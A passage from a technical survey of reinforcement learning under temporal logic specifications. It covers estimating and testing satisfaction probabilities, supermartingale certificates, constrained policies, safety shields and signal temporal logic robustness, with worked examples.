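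The theorem concerns the optimal policy, so it also gives little information about a trained network. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that convergence guarantees for neural networks are not well developed, and they don't try to measure how far a trained policy falls short of the optimal one. Their definition of an MDP allows continuous states, but the proof assumes that successful runs end in groups of states they can't leave, which the casino example shows is not always true. The method still relies on the proposition that the automaton's state determines the frontier, which the corridor example contradicts. In a 2019 preprint of the same title, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening were more cautious, writing that theoretical guarantees are not possible in general for uncountably infinite state spaces.

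The 2023 paper also gives a formula for reading the maximum satisfaction probability off the value function:

maximum probability = (1 − η)/r × value of the best policy

where r is the reward and η is the discount factor at rewarded steps. The formula is exact only in the limit as η approaches 1. With η = 0.9, a run that earns five rewards and then fails adds 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, when it should add 0. A network's estimate of the value introduces further error, in either direction.

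### Results on finite and continuous tasks

For environments that PRISM could handle, Hasanbeig and colleagues compared these estimates with the maximum satisfaction probability PRISM calculated. The estimates are averages over ten training runs, with standard errors.

| Task | States | Learner's estimate | Maximum from PRISM | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect three items in order, then reach a checkpoint | 100 | 0.993 ± 0.007 | 1 | 1,500 |
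| Frozen lake, four regions in order | 400 | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.972 | 7,000 |
| Frozen lake, four regions in order | 1,600 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.947 | 5,000 |
| Pac-Man | 4,251,000 | 0.282 ± 0.049 | timed out | 180,000 |
| Mars rover, five actions | continuous | 0.991 ± 0.002 | not available | 50 |
| Mars rover, continuous actions, 13 automaton states | continuous | none | not available | 17,000 |
| Cart and pole, continuous actions | continuous | none | not available | 100 |

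The first four tasks use a Q-table. Most of the estimates for finite tasks are within a few hundredths of PRISM's value, but on the 400-state lake the gap is 0.24. This could mean that the policies were poor or only that their Q-values had not converged. The two figures don't show which, because PRISM's value is the best that any policy could achieve and the estimate is the learner's own. Neither directly measures how often the trained policy succeeds.

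For the tasks with continuous actions, Hasanbeig and colleagues report no satisfaction probability. In the cart-and-pole task, the cart must visit two regions infinitely often, keep the pole from falling and avoid the unsafe parts of the track. They plot the return, which can show that learning has levelled off but not how often the formula holds. They also trained a network on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a well-known test of exploration, where the agent took 400,000 episodes and more than 4,000 minutes to learn to fetch a key and open a door. This is good evidence that the automaton helps with exploration, but it doesn't show how often the trained policy succeeds.

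### Calculating the probability from a finite model

If the environment has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a neural network policy can be checked like any other policy. A program can run the network once on each product state and keep only the transitions for the action the network picks, which leaves a Markov chain.

Suppose a trained robot must satisfy □◇user ∧ □¬obs, and its policy produces the following chain. The user is only in room B.

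| From | To |
|---|---|
| Start | junction 0.80, obstacle 0.20 |
| Junction | start 0.25, room A 0.72, storeroom 0.03 |
| Room A | room A 0.50, room B 0.50 |
| Room B | room A 1 |
| Storeroom | storeroom 1 |
| Obstacle | obstacle 1 |

The program first finds the groups of states that the robot can't leave: the two rooms together, the storeroom, and the obstacle. Only the rooms satisfy the formula. Once there, the robot visits room B infinitely often with probability 1, and would do so even if it moved from A to B only 1% of the time.

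It remains to calculate the probability of reaching the rooms. Let x be this probability from the start and y the probability from the junction. Then

x = 0.80y and y = 0.25x + 0.72

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = 0.2y + 0.72, so y = 0.9 and x = 0.72. The policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.72.

PRISM does the same for much larger chains, but it can run out of memory or time. In the 2023 experiments, it timed out on both Pac-Man environments, the smaller of which had 729,000 states. However, it was solving a harder problem there, finding the maximum satisfaction probability over all policies. For a continuous environment, a user can divide the space into cells and check the resulting finite model. This also requires a known model, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that such techniques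 failed to scale in their tests.

### Sampling runs from a simulator

A tester who has only a simulator can run the finished policy many times and count the failures. If the true satisfaction probability is below 0.99, the chance that 299 independent runs all succeed is less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. So 299 runs without a failure support a satisfaction probability of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

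| Satisfaction probability to support | Runs needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the network, the number of states or the transition probabilities. PAC learning needs far more samples because the algorithm has to find a nearly optimal policy, while the tester only has to measure one.

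The tester must fix the number of runs and the permitted number of failures in advance. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to show a satisfaction probability of at least 0.99 from 299 to 473. Retraining until a policy passes also weakens the evidence. If a designer trains 20 policies that each succeed with probability just under 0.99 and tests each of them 299 times, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%.

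The result also applies only to the distribution of starting states used in the test. A policy might fail from every start in one corner of the room and succeed from everywhere else. If that corner contains 1% of the possible starts, the policy's satisfaction probability is 0.99 for a random start and 0 for a user who always starts the robot in the corner.

Some simulators return a score for each run, which can also give a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a score that is never positive when a run of fixed length violates the task. The probability is then at least the average score divided by the highest possible score. If the highest score is 2 and the average is 1.5, the policy succeeds at least 75% of the time. But for a policy that always succeeds with a score of 0.2, the bound is only 10%, so counting successes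 is more informative for estimating the probability.

### Why sampling can't settle "infinitely often"

Every simulated run is finite, so sampling works directly only for formulas whose truth can be determined from a finite run. A finite run can show that □¬obs is false, but not that it is true. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision at each step. The probability that it completes 299 runs of 100 steps without a collision is 0.74, but over an infinite run it collides with probability 1.

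A finite run can't show whether □◇user holds, because Abate and Ichtchenko prove that adding or removing any finite beginning leaves the truth of such a property unchanged. The calculation on the finite chain avoids this difficulty by using information about which groups of states the robot can't leave, which observed runs alone don't reveal.

A tester can instead check a version with deadlines, such as □[0,1000] ◇[0,5] user. If 299 runs all satisfy it, the usual bound applies to the first 1,005 steps but not to later ones.

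### Testing before and after training

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) combine this kind of test with training. They start with an already safe controller and use reinforcement learning only to make it faster.

1. They test the safe controller while adding small random changes to its commands. If every run satisfies the formula, they widen the range of the changes and test again, and they keep the widest range that passes.
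2. They train an agent to choose the changes within this range, rewarding it for getting closer to the goal than the safe controller would have.
3. They test the trained agent with new runs.

The last test is necessary because random changes tend to cancel out, but an agent can push in the same direction at every step. In the experiment, the trained agent mostly chose changes near the edge of the allowed range.

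Each test uses the robustness of a run, a number that is negative if the run violates the formula. Let ρ* be the lowest robustness among N runs. With confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new run has robustness of at least ρ* with probability at least 1 − ε. If ρ* is not negative, the satisfaction probability is at least 1 − ε with the same confidence. Setting ε to 0.01 and N to 299 gives the 95% confidence calculated above.

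In an experiment by Krasowski and colleagues, a robot had to reach a goal while a single obstacle moved through its area. Whenever the obstacle was ahead and on course to come within 0.4 metres in the next second, the robot had to turn away in a prescribed direction. Each test used 50 simulated runs, enough for 92.3% confidence that the satisfaction probability was at least 0.95.

| Controller | Lowest score in 50 runs | Mean score in 200 runs | Standard deviation |
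|---|---|---|---|
| Safe controller | 0.276 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Trained agent | 0.221 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

The safe controller with random changes also had a lowest score of 0.276. These lowest scores are all positive, so every run in the tests satisfied the formula. The scores don't show how far the robot stayed from the obstacle, because a run that satisfies the formula is scored on its progress and speed. The evidence that training improved performance is weak, because the means differ by 0.02 and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03 if the two sets of runs were independent. The permitted changes were also tiny, at most 0.002 metres per second in speed and 0.01 radians per second in turning rate.

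The formula begins with "always", but a run lasted at most 300 steps of 0.033 seconds, so the guarantee covers about ten seconds. Krasowski and colleagues also ran the agent on a physical robot in the Robotarium, a testbed that researchers can use remotely, but the 95% figure comes from simulated runs.

The theorem assumes that the distribution of the system's behaviour stays the same over time. If a robot satisfies its formula with probability 0.995 on a dry floor and 0.90 on a wet one, 299 successful runs on the dry floor don't establish the probability on the wet one. A worn tyre or a faster obstacle also changes the distribution, so the tester needs new runs.

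### Certificates for infinite runs

A proof can cover infinite runs without sampling any of them. A *supermartingale certificate* for □◇user is a function W that gives each state a non-negative number. Until the user appears, W must fall on average by at least some fixed amount at every step. Because W can't fall below zero, the user must eventually appear, and the same argument applies to each later appearance. These conditions can be used in continuous spaces because they don't require the robot to return to exactly the same state.

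*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce such a certificate. Suppose a robot goes round a loop of three states and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in the user's state, with a discount factor of 0.9. The certificate is W = 10 − V, where V is the value of a state and 10 is the largest possible value.

| State | V | W |
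|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the user | 2.99 | 7.01 |
| One step before the user | 3.32 | 6.68 |
| With the user | 3.69 | 6.31 |

W falls at each step towards the user and may rise again after the visit. Abate and colleagues prove that this works for □◇user in finite and continuous spaces if the policy reaches the user with probability 1 and the expected time until the next visit has a fixed upper bound. They prove similar results for other LTL formulas.

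This solves only part of the problem Shao describes. The theorem assumes a policy that already satisfies the formula with probability 1, so it doesn't guarantee that learning will find one. A neural network gives only an approximate value function, and someone must still check that W falls wherever it should. That check requires knowing the average value of W after each step. Abate and colleagues tested the method only on finite grid worlds, where they solved for the values directly and confirmed the satisfaction probabilities with PRISM.

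The theorem also excludes some policies that satisfy their formula. The gambler in the casino eventually stays in debt forever with probability 1, but no level of debt makes it certain that he will stay in debt. The first of Abate and colleagues' two reward designs needs a region of debt that he is certain never to leave for this formula. Abate and Ichtchenko give more general rules under which every chain that satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 has a certificate, as long as its states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This includes the casino but not a rover with continuous coordinates.

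*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of satisfying an LTL formula when that probability is below 1. Its algorithm computes these bounds for several systems with infinitely many states. The algorithm constructs the policy and the certificate together, both as polynomials of a chosen degree, so it doesn't check an already trained neural network.

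## How can an agent earn reward while a formula acts as a constraint?

In most methods described so far, the reward serves only to make the agent satisfy the formula. Designers often also care about things the formula leaves out, such as energy use or travel time. The formula then determines which policies are acceptable, and an ordinary reward ranks them.

Papers use the phrase "LTL constraints" for two different problems. In one, the agent maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and the reward only decides between policies that are equally good at that. In the other, the agent maximises the reward while the satisfaction probability stays above a threshold θ:

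maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …  subject to  Pr(π ⊨ φ) ≥ θ

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) poses the threshold problem in this form for formulas that forbid something.

### Why the best policy may randomise

The robot that can rush or creep to a goal shows how the two answers differ. Suppose each step uses one unit of energy, without discounting, and the designer wants a success probability of at least 0.85.

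| Policy | Success probability | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| Always rush | 0.80 | 1 |
| Always creep | 0.90 | 10 |
| Creep up to seven times, then rush | 0.852 | 5.7 |
| Rush with probability 1/11 at each step | 0.85 | 5.5 |

A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula always creeps, however much energy that takes. Always rushing uses the least energy but violates the constraint. The policy that meets the constraint with the least energy randomises, although a robot that counts its steps can meet it with almost as little energy without randomising.

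A fixed penalty for hitting the obstacle can't replace the threshold. With a penalty of c, the average loss is 1 + 0.2c for rushing and 10 + 0.1c for creeping. Always rushing is best if c is below 90, and always creeping is best if c is above 90. At 90, every policy has the same average loss, including those that break the constraint. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that these methods often work well in practice but can't guarantee that the constraint holds at any given time.

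In other tasks the robot also has to randomise at the right moment. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which a robot can wait in a room or leave it, and leaving is equally likely to lead to the target or a trap. The robot must avoid the trap with probability at least 0.9, so the best policy leaves in 20% of runs. A robot that tosses a new coin at every step eventually leaves with probability 1, so it falls into the trap half the time. The robot instead has to toss the coin once, at the start, and stick to the result.

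### Counting visits

When the transition probabilities are known, a planner can find such policies with an *occupancy measure*, which gives the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Let x_r and x_c be the expected numbers of rushes and creeps from the start. The robot acts at the start once at the beginning and once more after every creep that leaves it there, so

x_r + x_c = 1 + 0.9x_c

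The success probability is 0.8x_r + 0.09x_c, which must be at least 0.85, and the energy is x_r + x_c. Both expressions are linear, so a linear program can minimise the energy. The solution is x_r = 0.5 and x_c = 5. Dividing x_r by the total of 5.5 gives the policy's probability of rushing, 0.5/5.5 = 1/11.

With discounting, a visit at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. The discounted measure y(s, a) must satisfy one equation for each state s:

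Σₐ y(s, a) = (1 if s is the initial state, otherwise 0) + γ Σⱼ,ₐ y(j, a) P(j, a, s)

The left side is the flow out of s and the right side is the flow into it. The expected return is the sum of r(s, a) y(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear too.

In *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) maximise a discounted reward while requiring an LTL formula to hold with probability 1. They assume that the model is known and that at least one policy achieves this probability. They use two occupancy measures. The discounted measure y gives the return. The measure x, which they use to enforce the formula, is undiscounted because a success after 1,000 steps must count as much as one after ten. They also add the sink that Hahn and colleagues introduced, which a policy reaches with probability 1 exactly when it satisfies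 the formula with probability 1. The total flow into the sink under x must therefore equal 1.

The two measures must also describe the same policy, so in each state x and y must divide their visits among the actions in the same proportions. This condition is not linear. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore give each state-action pair a variable that is either 0 or 1. At most one of these variables can be 1 in each state, and when a pair's variable is 0, both x and y must be 0 for that pair. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which standard software can solve, although it is much harder than a linear program.

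These variables also restrict the search to deterministic policies, which can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at a charging dock and nothing in the user's room next door. It must satisfy □◇user, which means visiting the user infinitely often. A one-state automaton is enough for this formula, and γ is 0.9. A deterministic memoryless policy has to leave the dock after one step on every visit, so a robot that starts there earns 5.26. A robot that leaves with probability 0.01 at each step also satisfies the formula with probability 1, but earns 9.91. Rarer visits to the user bring the return closer to 10, but a robot that never leaves the dock violates the formula. So no policy is optimal, and the mixed-integer program finds the best one only within its restricted class.

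In the main case study, a nursery robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time. It must check on a baby repeatedly, recharge after each check, tell an adult if it has disturbed the baby, and never enter a danger zone. On a grid of 20 cells, the automaton has 57 states and the product has 1,140. The program has 9,121 continuous and 4,560 binary variables, and took less than ten minutes to solve. The running time depends heavily on the reward as well as the size of the grid. With 100 cells, it was 46 seconds when the reward for being with the baby was 10, and 5,092 seconds when the reward was 50.

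*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) maximises the probability of satisfying one formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another above a threshold. A finite run can satisfy either formula. Once the agent has satisfied one, it switches to the policy most likely to satisfy the other. Both probabilities are then linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear program can solve the problem without binary variables, even when the threshold is below 1.

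### Learning the most reliable policy at the lowest cost

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn enough about them to plan. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for this case. Among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula, it looks for one with the lowest cost, within chosen tolerances for both probability and cost. A policy's cost is the expected total cost before a successful run settles in its final set of states, plus a weight λ times the average cost per step after that.

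They make three assumptions. The agent can sample any action in any state on demand, it knows a lower bound β on the smallest non-zero transition probability, and every step has a positive cost. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It samples every state-action pair on the order of 1/β times to learn which transitions are possible, and finds the accepting maximal end components (AMECs).
2. In each AMEC, it plans a policy with a low average cost and adds a small probability of random actions.
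3. It plans the cheapest route to the AMECs, with a large charge for never arriving.
4. It joins these policies together.

The random actions are necessary because the lowest-cost behaviour inside an AMEC may never visit an accepting state. In one example, a loop that costs 4 per step misses the accepting state, while choosing uniformly among all permitted actions costs 5. Following the loop with rare random actions costs only slightly more than 4 and still visits the accepting state infinitely often with probability 1.

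However, the resulting policy can be useless in practice. When Voloshin and colleagues gave a robot the task of going back and forth between an office and a coffee room forever, it learned to stand still and occasionally move at random, so a single round trip could take exponentially long. They suggest adding deadlines to the formula or changing the costs to favour frequent visits. With a deadline of five steps for each trip, the robot completed a round trip every ten steps.

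According to their main theorem, the number of samples needed for each state-action pair is, ignoring logarithmic factors, of the order of

1/β + (1/ε_V²) · ( |S|²V̄⁴ / (c_min² ε_φ⁴) + λ² Σᵢ |Aᵢ|²c_max² / (1 − Δᵢ)² )

Here ε_φ and ε_V are the tolerances for the probability and the cost, V̄ is an upper bound on the cost, and c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest costs of a step. |Aᵢ| is the number of states in the i-th AMEC, and Δᵢ is closer to 1 the longer the starting state in that AMEC affects later behaviour. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues because β gives the algorithm information about the transition probabilities.

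The bound is far too large to use for planning. With 100 states, V̄ = 100, c_min = 1, ε_V = 1 and ε_φ = 0.1, the term for reaching the AMECs is already 10¹⁶. In a Pac-Man task on a 5 × 8 grid, Voloshin and colleagues calculate that finding the AMECs should take about 350 samples per pair, but their algorithm found a good policy after 11. They counted a run as successful if the agent ate the food and avoided the ghost for 100 steps, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agent could avoid the ghost forever.

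Their algorithm learned faster than the accepting-frontier method on this task and on a version of the car-in-a-valley problem with 1,024 states. It had an advantage in this comparison because it can sample any state directly, while a Q-learner has to travel there.

Wagner and colleagues reduce the number of samples for a related problem, in which both the objective and the constraint are probabilities of visiting a place infinitely often. Their bound is on the order of 1/p + B/ε² for each pair, where B bounds the expected time before a run settles and p is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities inside end components. They restate Voloshin and colleagues' bound, for the case without costs or a constraint, as 1/β + |S|²B/ε⁴. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, the term containing B is a million times smaller in the new bound, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove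 that no algorithm can do much better. Their algorithm still requires B as an input, and its finite-sample guarantee depends on p.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* also prioritises satisfaction probability over reward, for formulas such as □◇user that stay true when any finite prefix is added to a run. It proves that, with suitable reward parameters, a memoryless policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability and comes within ε of the best performance on the designer's own reward. The theorem shows only that such parameters exist.

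### Blocking unsafe actions during training

All these guarantees apply only to the final policy. While learning, an agent may hit the obstacle thousands of times, which is harmless in a simulator but not with a real robot.

A *shield* is a monitor that, from the first step of training, blocks actions that could violate a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from two automata. The first represents the formula. The second, called an abstraction, describes which observations can follow which actions. The abstraction contains no probabilities and can be coarse, but it must include everything that can really happen.

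A program then treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses each observation and the agent chooses each action. It finds the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the agent in these states. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

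Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the agent can close it, so the agent doesn't have to overflow the tank to learn this limit. Computing the shield took less than a second.

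This guarantee doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it also holds for neural networks. In a driving task with a deep Q-network, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four domains tested, and in most cases learned faster. If the learner can observe the shield's state, Q-learning still converges to the best policy that the shield allows.

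The guarantee fails if the abstraction is wrong. If 3 litres per second could flow into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could make it overflow. This kind of shield also exists only if the agent can stay safe in the worst case. On Hasanbeig and colleagues' noisy grid, any move can go in any direction, so every action could eventually lead to a collision and no shield exists.

### Why shields cover "never" but not "eventually"

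Shields work for safety formulas because every violation shows up in a finite run, so an agent that never takes an action leading to a violation satisfies the formula. Shields don't guarantee ◇goal. If a robot can wait or go to the goal, waiting one more step never makes the goal unreachable, so a shield would let the robot wait forever, which violates the formula.

A shield can make a robot reach a goal if there is a deadline. If the robot must arrive within 20 steps and the journey takes five, the shield can let it wait for 15 steps and then force it to go. Without a deadline, the shield can keep the robot out of places from which it could never reach the goal, but the reward has to make it go to the goal.

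### Shields that allow some risk

When no action is completely safe, a shield can limit the probability of a violation. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tracks a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that it can still allow. It permits an action only if the budget is at least the expected budget needed afterwards, even under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data.

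In the example with the obstacle, a success probability of at least 0.85 gives the robot a risk budget of 0.15. Rushing uses 0.20, so the shield stops the robot from rushing with certainty on the first step. Creeping has an immediate risk of only 0.01. If the robot is still at the start after creeping once, its budget rises to (0.15 − 0.01)/0.9, or about 0.156, because runs that have already reached the goal no longer use any. After seven creeps the budget is 0.205, and the shield allows the robot to rush. At the start, the shield also allows the robot to choose between rushing and always creeping with probability 0.5 each, which uses exactly 0.15.

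Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle unknown transition probabilities by using existing data to estimate a range for each one and building the shield for the worst case. With high confidence, every policy the agent uses during or after training then meets the threshold. If the ranges allow a creep to hit the obstacle with probability 0.02 and reach the goal with probability 0.08, even a robot that always creeps might fail 20% of the time. The designer would then need more data to show that any policy meets the threshold of 0.85. In their experiments, the shields kept the agent safe, and its return improved as the amount of data grew. Shields based on a single estimate of each probability could let the agent violate the constraint.

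The threshold applies to each episode, so violations can still add up during training. With a budget of 0.15, a robot could hit the obstacle in about 150 of 1,000 training episodes without breaking the guarantee. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with shields of this kind had a few accidents on a slippery grid with lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training. These results are averages over five runs.

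Shields that need no model have weaker guarantees early in training. *RECREG* (2026) guarantees safety from the start only when the transition probabilities are known. Its model-free version has to learn to estimate the risk of each action, and these estimates are guaranteed to converge. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) also depends on how accurate its learned risk estimates are, and its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments.

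## How do agents learn to meet formulas about real-valued signals?

An LTL proposition such as "obs" is either true or false, so a robot that passes 1 cm from an obstacle satisfies □¬obs just as fully as one that passes at 1 m. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses the distance itself to score how strongly each run satisfies or violates the formula.

### Robustness

The basic statements of STL are predicates f(s) ≥ c, where f is a function of the state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and c is a threshold. The logical and temporal operators are those of LTL, and the temporal ones can carry time intervals. The score is called *robustness*, written ρ. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define it at step t with these rules:

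- ρ(f ≥ c) = f(sₜ) − c
- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(□φ) = the infimum of ρ(φ) over step t and all later steps
- ρ(◇φ) = the supremum of ρ(φ) over the same steps
- ρ(φ U ψ) = the supremum, over all steps t′ from t on, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ) before t′

On a finite run, the infimum is the lowest value and the supremum is the highest. If an operator has a time interval, only the steps in that interval count.

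Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle and eventually come within 0.5 m of a goal. Its run has five steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Obstacle distance − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 − goal distance | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

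The "always" part has robustness 0.2, the lowest value in its row, and the "eventually" part has robustness 0.1, the highest value in its row. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.1, so the run would still satisfy the formula if every distance changed by less than 0.1 m.

The score depends on a single number in the table, the goal distance at step 4. A robot that stayed 3 m from the obstacle throughout would also score 0.1.

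### Should the agent maximise probability or robustness?

A designer can train an agent to maximize average robustness instead of the probability of satisfying the formula, but the two objectives can conflict. Suppose a robot can head for either of two goal regions. It always reaches the narrow one, with an average robustness of 0.1. It reaches the wide one 90% of the time, with an average robustness of 1.0 when it succeeds and a robustness of −0.1 when it misses. Heading for the wide region gives a higher expected robustness (0.89 against 0.1) but a lower satisfaction probability (90% against 100%).

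Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, claim that under three assumptions the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. They divide the space into regions and assume that each region either satisfies the inner formula everywhere or violates it everywhere. They also assume that robustness is bounded, and that regions closer to satisfaction are at least as likely to exceed any given robustness. The example above can meet all three assumptions if both goal regions border the starting region and the robot has time for only one move, so the claim can't be right as stated. In the proof, they raise the satisfaction probability while holding the average robustness of successful runs and of failed runs fixed, but a change of policy can alter all three at once.

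*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) also avoids optimising expected robustness because a policy might score very well on a few runs and violate the formula on many others.

Robustness still has two advantages. It ranks policies even when none can satisfy the formula, as on Hasanbeig and colleagues' noisy grid, and it gives a learner partial credit for near misses. Jones and colleagues tested the second advantage in two simulated navigation tasks, where a robot travelled between coloured regions using four noisy moves.

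| Task | Trained to maximise | Satisfaction probability | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a blue region within 20 time units, then stay out of blue for 4 | probability | 1 | 0.229 |
| Same task | robustness | 1 | 0.262 |
| Visit a blue and a green region every 4 time units, over 12 units | probability | 0 | −0.643 |
| Same task | robustness | 1 | 0.105 |

Training took 300 episodes for the first task and 1,200 for the second. In the second task, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that almost alternates between blue and green gets no reward, so it searches more or less at random until it succeeds. If the reward is robustness, that run scores better than one that stays far from both regions. With unlimited training, the first agent should also find a policy that succeeds, so the difference is in how fast they learn. Jones and colleagues report one trained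 policy for each objective and task, so luck may account for some of the gap.

Their learning rule has a flaw that affects only the robustness objective. For a formula of the form ◇ψ, the score of a run is the highest robustness of ψ along it, so the rule replaces the usual sum of rewards with a maximum:

Q(s, a) moves towards max( ρ(ψ) at s, γ max Q(s′, a′) )

Suppose a robot reached a robustness of 0.5 earlier in the run and is now in a state with robustness 0. One action leads to 0.6 for certain, and another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second action is worth 0.75 on average, because the run keeps the 0.5 it already reached if the action leads to 0. Under the rule, the second action is worth only 0.5, so the robot picks the first. Jones and colleagues prove that their Q-values converge, but the limits are not the expected robustness. Including the best robustness so far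 in the state would correct this. The satisfaction probability needs no such correction if γ is 1, because later steps can't improve a run that has already satisfied ψ.

### Breaking the formula into timed subgoals

The agent of Jones and colleagues needs the last τ regions it visited as part of its state to determine whether the inner formula holds. With 16 regions and τ = 4, there are up to 65,536 such histories, although many are impossible because the robot moves only between neighbouring regions. A window of 100 steps would produce far too many histories to store in a table. The method is also limited to formulas with a single ◇ or □ around an inner formula with a short time limit.

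*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) avoids the window by fixing times in advance. For example, the formula ◇[0,160] A ∧ ◇[0,160] B requires the robot to visit A and B by step 160, but leaves the exact times and the order open. Choosing times, say step 35 for A and step 120 for B, turns the task into a sequence of ordinary goals. The state then only has to record the current step, the number of goals reached and whether the robot has broken any constraint.

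The agent trains a policy that takes the schedule of chosen times as an input. It receives a reward at every step for being near the current goal, a bonus for each goal reached and for finishing, a penalty for breaking a constraint, and the robustness at the end. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how well a given schedule will work. During training, half the schedules are random, 40% come from a search guided by the critic, and 10% are the best from earlier training. After training, the agent picks the schedule that the critic rates highest.

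Meng and colleagues tested this on ten formulas in each of five simulated environments, with seven training runs for each. In the easiest environment, a point moving in a plane, TGPO succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a version of Jones and colleagues' method that stores the whole trajectory. TGPO succeeded 86.5% of the time with a quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, where most of the other methods stayed below 10%. The other methods had an advantage because they kept the best of ten attempts from each starting state, while TGPO had one attempt.

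They also removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered, using the point in the plane.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness at the end only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and a penalty for broken constraints | 46.9% |
| Both, with a bonus for each goal reached | 49.8% |
| Both, with a reward for being near the current goal | 84.6% |
| All of them | 89.0% |

The first row differs from the 2015 result, where robustness worked much better than a reward for success. The tasks here last 100 steps instead of 12, and the agent gets its score only at the end. That score depends on one moment of the run, so it gives the agent little guidance about the other 99 steps.

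Meng and colleagues prove nothing about convergence to the best policy. In their problem, the current state and action fully determine the next state, so their success rates measure how many starting positions the policy can handle, not how it copes with noise. TGPO chooses its schedule once, at the start, which would be a drawback if random events could delay the robot. They also leave out formulas with "or" and formulas of the form □◇, because these need extra variables, one for every step that the □ covers. The task that separated the two objectives in 2015, visiting blue and green repeatedly, has the form □◇.

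### A list of running clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues instead translate the formula into a timed automaton, which is an automaton with a clock. For example, a robot might have to return to an area within one second each time it leaves. Each departure starts a new deadline, and several can be running at once. The method therefore keeps a list of clocks, each with its own record of progress, and adds the list to the agent's state. The list is usually much shorter than the full history because it contains only what the remaining deadlines require.

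The rewards use two discount factors, following the scheme that Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues introduced for LTL in 2019. To account for robustness, the machine treats each measurement as if it were noisy. In one example, a position 0.1 inside the boundary of an area counts as inside with probability 0.6, and a position 0.5 inside counts with probability 1. An agent that keeps a larger margin therefore receives more reward.

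According to their theorem, a policy whose expected return is 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. But a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step. For ◇goal, the automaton gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal. If that takes 20 steps and the discount factor until then is 0.99, even a perfect policy has a return of about 0.82. The theorem therefore applies to formulas that only forbid things, but not to the tasks in their experiments, which all include places to reach.

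In those experiments, the agent controls a one-dimensional position in five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. It must go beyond 3, then below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. The highest possible robustness is 1.5, because 4.5, the midpoint between 3 and 6, is 1.5 from each. In a harder version, the agent must also return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to either side.

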